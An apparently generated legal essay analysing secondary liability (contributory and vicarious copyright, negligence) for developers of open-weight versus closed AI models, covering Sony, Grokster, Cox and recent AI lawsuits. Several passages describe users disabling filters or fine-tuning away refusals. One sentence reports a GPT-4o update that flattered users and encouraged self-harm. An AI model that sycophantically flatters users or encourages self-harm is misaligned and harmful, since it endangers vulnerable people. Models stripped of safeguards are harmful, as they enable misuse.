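# Secondary Liability and Open-Weight AI Models

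## Open weights, closed models and liability for other people's acts

Secondary liability makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another commits. Courts developed its modern rules in disputes over video recorders, file-sharing software, internet connections and guns, which most people use lawfully but some do not. AI models now raise the same problem, because some people use them to break the law. Whether the company that trained a model must pay for the damage depends in part on how it made the model available. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access.

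### What a person with the weights can do

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a picture. Its weights are the numbers in that function, often billions, that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) attributes both how a model writes and what it can recognise in an image to its weights. Anyone who has the weights, some published code and suitable hardware can run the model.

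The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model on servers it controls. Customers type into a website such as ChatGPT, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can screen requests, keep records, check who the customer is and close the account.

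A person who has the weights can avoid all of this. They can run the model on their own machine, where the developer sees neither the prompts nor the results. They can switch off the filters that developers place around a model to block harmful requests, a step that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples they choose, until it stops refusing the requests its developer taught it to refuse. A company that serves a model can add a watermark to every picture, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that someone who downloads the model can run it without one. Access to the weights also lets researchers study how the model's internal calculations lead to an answer, which an API generally does not allow.

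The contrast between open and closed models has limits. The largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attributes the risk from them mainly to well-resourced wrongdoers. Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some closed developers let customers fine-tune models through the API, which customers can use to remove safeguards. He also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it examined. But a closed developer that notices a customer removing safeguards can suspend the customer and withdraw the altered model.

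No developer can take back published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August 2025 it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found was downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but copies that people already have will keep working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, such deletions still hinder many casual wrongdoers, who can no longer find a download.

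Whether a model is open or closed affects when its developer can be at fault. An open developer's last real decision about a version of its model is the decision to publish it. It must decide with incomplete knowledge because, as Ramakrishnan observes, the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities, including harmful ones, may be discovered only after release. A closed developer keeps making decisions for as long as the service runs, and a court can examine each of them.

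### Degrees of openness

AI models range from fully published to accessible only through the developer's servers. Nobel and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the closed end. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is near the open end, with a licence that allows commercial use and any alteration. Meta's Llama models fall in the middle. Anyone can obtain the weights, but the licence forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

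Standard open-source licences do not allow restrictions of that kind. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source, rules out discrimination against any field of use, so a developer that chooses the common MIT or Apache licence gives up control over what people do with the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) gives this as the reason developers began writing their own licences. A custom licence lets the developer sue a user who breaks its terms, but it does not disable that user's copy of the model and is unlikely to stop someone who already intends a crime.

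Developers can also use structured access, which gives vetted researchers or companies more access than the general public, in some cases to the weights themselves. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, OpenAI asks users to verify their identity before using its models for high-risk security work, and reserves part of the programme for researchers it invites. In 2026, Anthropic released one powerful model to a limited group, including operators of critical infrastructure, before offering it more widely.

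Staged release varies access to a model over time. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can, which is no longer possible once the weights are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also separates open from closed models at this point, where the developer's relationship to its own model changes in kind. Theft can also turn a closed model into an open one, and Ramakrishnan counts poor security for weights among the ways a developer can enable misuse.

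### Who controls what after release

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the production of AI output into eight stages, from the creative works that supply training data to the later adjustment of a finished system. Companies or users make choices with legal consequences at each stage. Five parties matter after training, and one person can fill several of these roles, such as a user who downloads a model, alters it and runs it alone.

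| Party | With an open-weight model | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to publish; afterwards, only what it publishes next | Controls all of these, and also access, filters, updates and records while the service runs |
| Host | Decides which files to store and serve, what to display about their origin and who may download them; can delete its own copy | Usually has no separate role, because the developer serves the model itself |
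| Fine-tuner | Controls its altered version and whether to republish it | Works through the developer's API, and the developer can withdraw the altered version |
| Business that builds a product | Decides which data and tools the product can reach, which actions need human approval and what to log | Makes the same choices, but the developer can cut off its access |
| End user | Controls the prompts, the use of the output and, on their own machine, every setting | Controls the prompts and the use of the output |

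Buytaert, who founded the open-source web publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that legal responsibility should track these powers. He writes that the Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the site runs on its code. The project is responsible for what it controls, such as how it handles reports of security flaws. This principle is appealing as a guide to regulation, but it does not settle how a court should treat a developer that had control and chose to give it up, which is the hard case for open weights.

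Long chains also make it harder to find the responsible party. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails that criminals built on GPT-J, an openly available model. One group trained GPT-J, at least one other made the tool, and a user sent the fraudulent email to the victim. Casper and colleagues add that such chains often cross borders.

### Direct and secondary liability

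Direct liability falls on the person who commits a wrong, and secondary liability falls on someone else because of that wrong, so the plaintiff must first prove that the wrong took place. If a film studio has licensed the pictures a user sells, or a company has hired the user to test its network by breaking in, the user has done nothing unlawful and nobody can be secondarily liable, whatever the developer knew or hoped. The plaintiff need not sue the user, though, and often has good reason not to, because the user may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, while the developer has money.

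AI complicates the requirement, because software can cause harm that no person intended. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. The software is not a legal person and cannot commit fraud in the legal sense, so there may be no wrong for which its developer could be secondarily liable. The customer may not have a negligence claim either, since negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Some scholars would treat the developer as the software's employer. Ramakrishnan would instead have courts widen the duty of care. The problem does not arise when a human user chooses to commit the wrong and uses the model as a tool.

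With closed models it is also less clear who acted. The model generates the picture on the developer's servers, so a plaintiff can argue that the developer itself made the unlawful copy and is directly liable. An open developer takes no part in generating the picture, so a direct claim against it has to rest on something it did itself, such as copying protected works to train the model.

Four doctrines will decide most cases about users' wrongs:

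- Contributory liability is liability for helping another person's wrong with a guilty state of mind.
- Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because one could control the wrongdoer and profited from the wrong, or because the wrongdoer was one's agent.
- Aiding and abetting means knowingly giving substantial help to another's wrong, and is the general law's form of secondary liability outside copyright.
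- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone else, and reasonable care can include precautions against misuse by others.

Contributory liability, aiding and abetting, and negligence all depend on the defendant's own fault. Vicarious liability does not, so an employer pays for damage its delivery driver causes on the job even if it chose and trained the driver well. Negligence is not secondary liability, because the developer is liable for its own carelessness, even where the harm reached the victim through a user's crime.

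Courts treat vicarious and contributory liability as separate questions, even within one lawsuit. When record companies sued the internet provider Cox over its subscribers' piracy, an appeals court rejected the vicarious claim (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). In March 2026 the Supreme Court also rejected the contributory claim, because a provider is liable on that ground only if it intended its service to be used for infringement (Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*).

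Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Product liability, which makes commercial suppliers pay for harm from defective products, is less certain to apply. No state court has clearly decided whether software counts as a product, and even if it does, the doctrine would not cover many open releases because it depends on commercial sale or distribution.

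### Two developers, three wrongs

Suppose two companies train equally capable models. The open developer publishes its weights on Hugging Face under a permissive licence and charges nothing. The closed developer sells subscriptions and runs the model on its own servers. A user of each model then does the same three things, all unlawful where he lives. He sells pictures of a protected cartoon character. He breaks into a company's network, using the model to find weak points and write the code. He also makes a sexual deepfake, a fabricated but realistic image, of a real woman without her consent.

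Treating open and closed models as equally capable is a mild simplification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, and Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate of about three months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model of the time on one test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons.

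The three wrongs fall under different bodies of law. Copyright, which covers the cartoon pictures, has its own detailed case law on secondary liability. The break-in comes under computer-crime statutes and general tort law. The deepfake comes under privacy law and a growing number of statutes specific to such images. A developer could therefore be liable for one of the three and not for another, even if the model and the user are the same.

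Each developer's knowledge and ability to intervene are much the same whatever wrong the user commits. The closed developer received the prompts and may have stored them. It could have refused them or closed the account, and it collected a subscription fee throughout. The open developer did not know that the user existed, earned nothing from him and had no means of stopping him. But it chose to give up control of the model by releasing the weights, and the user may have trained away refusals that would have hindered him on the closed developer's service.

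### The argument that liability closes models

A common worry is that holding developers liable for users' wrongs would push them to close their models. An open developer cannot monitor, repair or withdraw its model after release, so its only sure protection is not to publish. A closed developer can lower its risk with filters, records and account checks, so liability falls harder on open release. If developers closed their models in response, the few companies that can afford to serve everyone would control the most capable AI. Outside researchers would lose the weights they need to study these systems and would have to rely on whatever access the companies grant. Misuse might fall, or it might move to copies already in circulation and to models from countries where the liability does not reach.

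The fear of concentration already drives politics. In July 2026, after reports that US officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, organised an industry letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention, and that Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and called for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. That dispute was about a ban, but liability could have a similar effect without any government forbidding a release.

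The first step of the argument, on which the rest depends, is nevertheless in doubt. Nobel and colleagues suspect that the present law already favours developers who give up control of their models. Open licences almost always disclaim liability. A developer without control over later uses can argue that it did not legally cause the harm, and that it was not at fault for omitting safeguards that users could remove anyway. Once altered copies have spread, a victim may also struggle to trace the harm to any one party. On this view, publishing the weights of a dangerous model may be the developer's least legally risky choice, even though it is the least reversible. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, treats open release as conduct for which a developer owes reasonable care. If he is right, the developer's inability to intervene after publication would not excuse it, because a jury could find that publishing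 the weights was itself careless.

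## Contributory copyright liability: lawful uses, knowledge and intent

Copyright law used to most clearly support the idea that a company lowers its risk by giving up control. From 1984, US courts protected companies that sold a product with lawful uses and had no further dealings with the buyer. They were harsher on companies that ran a service, because those companies could learn what their users did and cut them off. Published weights resemble such a product, while a closed model is a service. In March 2026 the Supreme Court gave services much of the protection that products already had.

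The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for infringement by others, so courts developed the rules themselves. For decades, most used a formula from a 1971 appeals decision, under which a person who knows of infringement and induces, causes or materially contributes to it is contributorily liable. Material contribution means substantial practical help, such as renting a market stall to a seller of pirated tapes. The formula is harder to apply to a general-purpose product whose maker knows only that some unidentified buyers will misuse it.

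### Sony: a product with lawful uses

Universal City Studios and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. An appeals court found Sony liable. In 1984 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

The majority borrowed a rule from patent law that lets a company sell a staple article of commerce, meaning an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses, even though some buyers will use it to infringe a patent. Under the copyright version, known as the staple-article rule, selling equipment does not make the seller contributorily liable if the equipment is capable of substantial non-infringing uses. The Betamax met this test because many broadcasters did not object to home recording, and because the Court held that recording a programme to watch it later was fair use, an exception to copyright. Without such a rule, film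 studios could have controlled the sale of a machine in which they owned no rights.

The Court also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers came at the moment of sale. Sony could not watch what they recorded or take the machine back. Later courts relied on this lack of continuing contact when they refused to apply the staple-article rule to online services. An open developer is in much the same position as Sony once someone has downloaded its weights.

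### Aimster and Grokster: file sharing

Napster, the first popular service for swapping music online, lost in court in 2001 partly because it kept a central index and could block users. Its successors tried to avoid both knowing about infringement and having control over users.

Aimster let people exchange files through instant-messaging programs and encrypted the transfers, so its operator could say he did not know what users copied. In 2003 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order against the service. Judge Richard Posner considered the encryption wilful blindness, which the law treats as knowledge. He could imagine lawful uses for Aimster, such as swapping music no longer under copyright, but its operator offered no evidence that anyone had used it lawfully, and its tutorial used copyrighted songs as examples.

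Posner also held that where infringing uses are substantial, a provider escapes liability only by showing that eliminating or substantially reducing them would have been disproportionately costly. If courts applied that test to AI, much would depend on how well safeguards work and what they cost. A closed developer can block requests for a famous character at modest expense. An open developer can remove pictures of the character from its training data or train the model to refuse, but users can undo some of that work, so the same spending buys less protection.

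The Supreme Court took a different approach two years later. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that ran on users' computers, without a central index like Napster's. Evidence from film and music companies suggested that around 90 per cent of the files available on the networks were copyrighted. The appeals court had nevertheless ruled for the software companies under *Sony*, because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know of specific infringements while they could still stop them.

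In 2005 all nine justices rejected that reading. They held that the staple-article rule stops a court from inferring guilty intent merely from what a product can do, but does not excuse a company whose words or conduct show the intent directly. A company that distributes a device with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the device has. The justices found evidence of that object in the companies' efforts to attract former Napster users, their failure to try to develop filters, and their advertising income, which increased with heavy use. The Court added in a footnote that failing to filter would not be enough for liability on its own if the product had substantial lawful uses.

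*Grokster* shows that an open developer's lack of contact with users may not protect it from a claim of inducement. The software companies in that case did not run the network and could not see individual transfers, but the claim rested on what they had done before a user transferred a file.

The justices disagreed about how much lawful use the staple-article rule requires. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, thought about 10 per cent was enough, since only about 9 per cent of Betamax recordings had been of programmes whose owners permitted copying. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three, thought the evidence of lawful use was too thin to decide the case without a trial. A general image or language model would satisfy both, but a small model that produces one kind of picture might not.

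### Cox: knowledge and continued service

Cox, the internet provider, has about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony Music and other record labels sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a subscriber's connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox warned subscribers, suspended some and reserved termination for those who received more than a dozen notices. According to the Supreme Court's majority opinion, the record companies pointed out that Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified.

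A jury found Cox contributorily and vicariously liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or about $100,000 a work. The appeals court upheld only the contributory finding, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe was enough for contributory liability.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a copyright owner has only two ways to prove the intent on which a provider's contributory liability depends:

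- Inducement, which means that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as when Grokster promoted its software as a tool for infringement.
- A service tailored to infringement, which means one that is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

Thomas relied on a line of decisions going back to 1911, when the Court held a film company liable for an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur*. The company had advertised the film for the infringing use, and the Court distinguished that from a seller's mere knowledge that a buyer would break the law. Knowing that some subscribers infringe and continuing to serve them satisfies neither ground for liability. Cox had not encouraged piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the majority as seemingly rejecting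 the old formula of knowledge plus material contribution. Posner's cost test, which made a provider liable for failing to take affordable precautions, is also hard to reconcile with the ruling. *Aimster* might still be decided the same way, because the operator's tutorial could count as inducement.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting, and that the majority had ruled them out without explaining why. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who announced that his last provider had cut him off for piracy. She would have ruled for Cox on the narrower ground that it did not know which person had infringed. The notices it received identified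 only a connection, which might serve a family, a hospital or a smaller internet company.

Justice Sotomayor's reasoning would leave closed developers more exposed than the majority's does. A closed developer often knows the account, the prompt and the resulting image, which is far more than Cox knew. An open developer usually knows none of this. Under her approach, contact with users would have remained a serious disadvantage of running a closed model.

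### AI lawsuits before Cox

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming among other things that they were contributorily liable when users obtained copies of its articles from ChatGPT and related products. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, let the contributory claim proceed. The companies invoked *Sony*, but he distinguished it partly because they had an ongoing relationship with their users, whereas Sony's contact with its customers had ended at the sale. On that reasoning, this distinction would not apply to an open developer with no such relationship.

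The main case about an openly released model is *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A group of artists sued Stability AI and three other companies. Stability had released versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion free of charge. The artists claimed that Stability induced infringement, on two theories. The first was that the model was itself an infringing work, so everyone who downloaded or used it infringed. The second was that Stability encouraged users to make infringing pictures.

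In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed the artists' inducement claim against Stability to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and considers only whether they make a plausible claim. The artists relied on a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cited research in which image generators sometimes reproduced their training images. Stability answered that one remark did not show an intent to promote infringement, and that the artists did not dispute that the model had lawful uses. Orrick thought it plausible that Stable Diffusion was "created to facilitate that infringement by design". He left for later the question of whether the reproduced images were a design feature or, as Stability maintained, a glitch. Loeb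 & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, notes that a similar claim survived against Runway, which had released an earlier version of the model.

The two rulings left both kinds of developer facing a contributory claim. The Times's claim depended on knowledge and continuing help, while the artists' claim depended on intent at the time of release.

### AI lawsuits since Cox

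Claims like the Times's have largely failed. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the Times and other news publishers gave up their material-contribution claims after OpenAI asked for judgment on the basis of *Cox*. Stein dismissed those claims with prejudice, so the publishers cannot bring them again. The Times and the Daily News tried to substitute new contributory theories against Microsoft, but he refused because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints so late. Because that ruling was procedural, it does not settle whether a chatbot company could induce infringement. The publishers' claims that the companies themselves copied their articles do not depend on the dismissed theory.

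Another group of publishers, led by Advance Local Media, followed in July 2026. Their contributory claim against the language model developer Cohere had survived in 2025 on theories of both material contribution and inducement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) predicts the same outcome for most remaining claims, because inducement requires evidence and most AI systems have lawful uses.

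Courts have been more receptive to inducement claims where a company took specific steps to encourage infringement. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with generated clips of the studios' superheroes and paid Instagram users to promote it in the same way, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The law firm Offit Kurman adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making videos of particular characters. In May 2026 a federal judge in California held that this targeted advertising was enough to plead inducement.

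A case against the chipmaker NVIDIA is closer to open release because it concerned software that customers ran themselves. NVIDIA published a toolkit for training language models, and authors alleged that it included scripts that downloaded and prepared The Pile, a collection of training data containing about 196,640 pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) argued that *Cox* protected the toolkit as a general-purpose platform with many legitimate uses. Judge Jon Tigar rejected the argument in the same month as the MiniMax ruling, as Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) describes. He looked at the scripts alone and found it plausible that their only purpose was to speed up infringement. He also found inducement plausible, holding that advertising is one example of encouragement and that plaintiffs need not prove advertising if they have other evidence.

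Tigar's decision matters for open releases because developers rarely publish weights alone. They add code, example prompts, training recipes and links to data, and a plaintiff can now try to isolate whichever part has the fewest lawful uses. The analogy with a model is imperfect, though, because a script that fetches one set of pirated books does the same thing every time, while a model's output depends on what the user asks for.

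Midjourney, which runs a closed image generator, is testing how much encouragement a plaintiff has to show. In July 2026 it asked a California court to reject Disney's contributory claim based on *Cox*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). The studios answered that *Cox* left claims of intentional promotion intact, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Midjourney replied on 25 August that the studios relied on inferences and on other people's conduct, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

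The court has not yet applied the new standard to the artists' claim against Stability. According to the law firm McKool Smith (2026), the court let the artists add allegations to their complaint early in 2026. In February, the court's calendar set the hearing on whether the case needs a trial for 17 February 2027 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Sarah Andersen’s copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies*, 2026). *Cox* weakens the theory that Stability encouraged infringing pictures. Research showing that a model sometimes reproduces its training images is evidence of what the model can do, but a court cannot infer intent from that when the model also has substantial lawful uses. The artists would need more evidence like the chief executive's boast. Their other theory depends on whether the weights contain copies of their work, which *Cox* did not address.

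### Four releases under the two grounds

None of these rulings is a final judgment against someone who published weights. Even so, the two grounds give fairly clear answers for some releases but not for others.

The first example is a general image model whose licence forbids infringement. If a user sells pictures of a cartoon character made with the model, the open developer has no contributory liability, because the model has many lawful uses and the developer has not encouraged the sales. The licence's ban on infringement helps as evidence, as Cox's contract with its subscribers did, but the developer does not need it. Choosing the MIT or Apache licence, which has no such clause, does not encourage infringement. Including the clause would also do little to protect a developer whose other conduct encouraged infringement.

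A developer that promotes the same model with pictures of famous characters is no longer protected by the model's lawful uses, because inducement is a separate ground for liability. The MiniMax ruling concerned a hosted service, but its reasoning does not depend on where the model runs, so a gallery of superheroes on a download page could be the same kind of evidence. Choosing the pictures for a launch is the developer's own conduct, but if users posted them to a public forum, the developer can argue, as Midjourney does, that the conduct was someone else's. Open release also makes this mistake harder to correct. The developer of a closed model can withdraw the advertisement and block the characters, but the developer of an open model can withdraw only the advertisement, and may then have to argue about which later infringements the advertisement caused.

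Small add-ons are harder to assess. Hobbyists often publish a file, much smaller than the model it modifies, that makes an image generator imitate one subject or artist. Such an add-on might be trained on the work of a single living illustrator. US copyright protects her pictures but not her style, so a user can make a new picture in that style without infringing. That is a substantial lawful use, and it should usually defeat the claim that the add-on is tailored to infringement. The publisher is at greater risk of liability if the add-on tends to reproduce her actual pictures, or if its page invites people to copy them instead of paying her.

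The publisher of an add-on trained on a protected cartoon character is in a weaker position. Almost every picture the add-on produces will show the character, so its lawful uses are limited to those such as parody, commentary and any private use a court considers fair. The publisher would want a court to consider the add-on together with the base model, which can draw many other things, but Tigar's treatment of the NVIDIA scripts suggests that a court might consider the add-on alone. Considering the two separately would protect the developer of the base model, which did not make the add-on.

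Omitting filters that would have been easy to include does not by itself make a developer liable, because *Grokster* and *Cox* both rule out contributory liability for merely failing to prevent infringement. The omission can still strengthen a case that rests on other evidence, as it did against Grokster. If an employee wrote in an internal message that the company left out the filter because customers wanted Disney characters, that message would be far more damaging than the missing filter. The same distinction between missing safeguards and evidence of intent applies to someone who removes the safeguards from a published model and releases an "uncensored" version. Most of the reasons people want such versions have nothing to do with copyright, so the label alone is weak evidence that the publisher intended infringement.

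### Notice and takedown for hosts of weights

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) separately protects hosts. Under one of its safe harbours for online companies, a host does not owe damages for storing users' infringing material if it meets certain conditions. When a copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the infringing material, the host must remove the material promptly. If the uploader objects in a counter-notice, the host restores the material unless the owner files a lawsuit. The host must also act on infringement it discovers itself, adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts, and take no direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

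The text of the statutory safe harbour fits a site such as Hugging Face when a user uploads weights and a copyright owner claims that the file is itself an infringing copy. It fits less well when the owner complains that people download the file and make infringing pictures at home. The safe harbour covers infringement that occurs by reason of storage on the host's system, but here the file might be lawful and the infringement happens elsewhere. The owner would also struggle to write a valid notice, because the site may hold no infringing picture to identify. Congress wrote the rules with web pages in mind, and how far they apply to weights is unsettled.

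Two other situations seem to fall outside the storage provision. A developer that publishes its own weights on its own site is not storing them for a user. A host that runs a model for visitors and returns new pictures is doing more than storing what somebody uploaded.

*Cox* reduced the incentive to comply with the conditions of the DMCA safe harbour. Sotomayor wrote that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete for internet access providers, and Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that it would no longer benefit them. The majority answered that the DMCA creates defences and does not impose liability, so a provider outside the safe harbour is not necessarily liable.

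Hosts still have more reason to comply than access providers do. A host stores files and sends copies to people who request them, so a copyright owner may accuse it of direct infringement, which *Cox* did not address, or of vicarious infringement. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* therefore expects most providers to keep following the rules for added protection. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court Reverses Fourth Circuit in $1 Billion Copyright Case* warns that companies that abandon their efforts could provoke Congress into changing the law.

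District courts do not yet agree on whether a host that ignores infringement notices is liable. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California allowed a photographer to pursue contributory, direct and vicarious claims against Twitter (now X), which he said had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the court distinguished Cox as a company that had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and insufficient action are not enough. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a later case about karaoke machines in which eBay had honoured the notices it received but had not prevented new listings. The court held that knowingly leaving listings up was not inducement. For a host of weights,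 prompt removal remains the cautious course and takes little effort.

### Whether open release still has an advantage

Before *Cox*, a developer's lack of contact with users could decide a contributory claim. If a film studio told an open-weight developer and a closed developer that a named user was selling pictures of its character, the open-weight developer could do nothing and faced little risk of liability. The closed developer could terminate the user's account, and if it did not, the studio could argue that the developer knew of the infringement and continued to help. *Cox* removes most of that difference, because continuing to serve a known infringer is no longer enough for liability.

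Closed developers cannot rely on *Cox* completely. The majority described a company that supplied an internet connection, could not tell one user from another and could not directly control how people used its service. A company whose model generates the image does much more, and a court could limit *Cox* for that reason or follow the California court that ruled against Twitter. But the majority's rule, as stated, does not depend on how much the provider knew, and it led the news publishers to drop their claims against OpenAI.

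Open developers keep some of their old advantage because there is usually less evidence to use against them. A closed developer continues to advertise, add features and choose which pictures to display, any of which could count as encouraging infringement. It also keeps records that a plaintiff can demand in a lawsuit. An open developer that publishes a model and does little afterwards produces less evidence, although its statements at launch may still be used against it years later.

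The requirement that a service be tailored to infringement favors closed services over narrow add-ons for open-weight models. A closed service can offer an artist's style or a cartoon character as one of thousands of things its model can draw, and the lawful uses of the whole service protect it. For open-weight models, people publish these capabilities as separate add-on files, and a court can judge each file by itself. The risk of liability therefore falls much more on the hobbyists who make the add-ons than on the company that released the general model.

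Contributory copyright liability now gives companies little reason to prefer either publishing a general model's weights or keeping them closed. A developer that kept its model closed could block infringing pictures, but *Cox* does not require it to do so. Running the model itself would also expose it to direct and vicarious claims that an open developer can more easily resist.

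## Vicarious liability: control and profit

*Cox* did not change the law of vicarious copyright liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the record companies had also asked the Supreme Court to revive their vicarious claim, but the Court declined to hear it. Copyright owners can no longer win by proving that a company knew of infringement and kept serving the infringer, so vicarious claims, which never required proof of knowledge, are now more attractive to them.

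### The two elements

A company is vicariously liable for someone else's copyright infringement if it both has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. It can be liable even if it did not know about the infringement and its product has lawful uses, because vicarious liability does not depend on intent.

Courts built this test by extending the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. They held dance hall owners liable when bands played unlicensed songs to paying customers, but did not hold landlords liable for a tenant's infringement if they charged a fixed rent and had no say in how the tenant used the building.

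In 1963 a federal appeals court in New York applied the dance-hall reasoning to H. L. Green, a department-store chain that let another company run the record counters in 23 of its stores. That company sold bootleg records. The court held Green liable, even though it did not know about the bootlegs, because it could dismiss the counter staff and took 10 or 12 per cent of the sales. The court wanted businesses in Green's position to police their sellers instead of benefiting from a failure to check.

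### From the flea market to the internet provider

Fonovisa, a Latin music company, sued Cherry Auction, which ran a flea market in Fresno, California. In 1991 sheriff's officers raided the market and seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings, but vendors went on selling them. The trial judge dismissed the case, but in 1996 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reinstated it. Cherry Auction could expel any vendor for any reason, and it controlled which customers came in. It took no commission on the recordings, but customers paid it for admission, parking and food, and the court accepted that the cheap counterfeits attracted them. Courts still ask whether infringement acts as a "draw" for customers.

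Five years later the same court applied the test to Napster. Users had to register, and Napster reserved the right to close any account. It also ran the central index of song files, so it could search for infringing titles by name. The court held that a company with a right to police its system must exercise that right as fully as the system's design allows. Napster did not have to recognise songs by their sound, because its software could not do that. Although Napster had no revenue yet, the court found a direct financial benefit, because the company's future income depended on attracting more users and the music attracted them.

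Grokster and StreamCast had neither user registration nor a central index, and in 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that they could not supervise their users. Grokster had reserved the right to end a user's access, but it had no practical way to do so without a log-in system. The film and music companies argued that the defendants could have redesigned the software to block infringing files. The court held that a company has a duty to police only if it already has the right and ability to supervise, so it did not matter whether the defendants could change software on other people's computers. The Supreme Court ruled against the two companies for inducement in 2005 and saw no need to decide the vicarious claim, so it did not review the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on control. The Ninth Circuit's decision remains the closest any appeals court has come to ruling on a company in the position of an open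 developer.

The claim against Cox failed on the profit requirement instead. Cox could cut off its subscribers, but the Fourth Circuit overturned the jury's vicarious liability finding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that Cox did not profit directly from infringement because subscribers paid the same flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The record companies would have needed evidence that people chose Cox, or paid it more, because they could infringe.

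### The user who sells cartoon pictures

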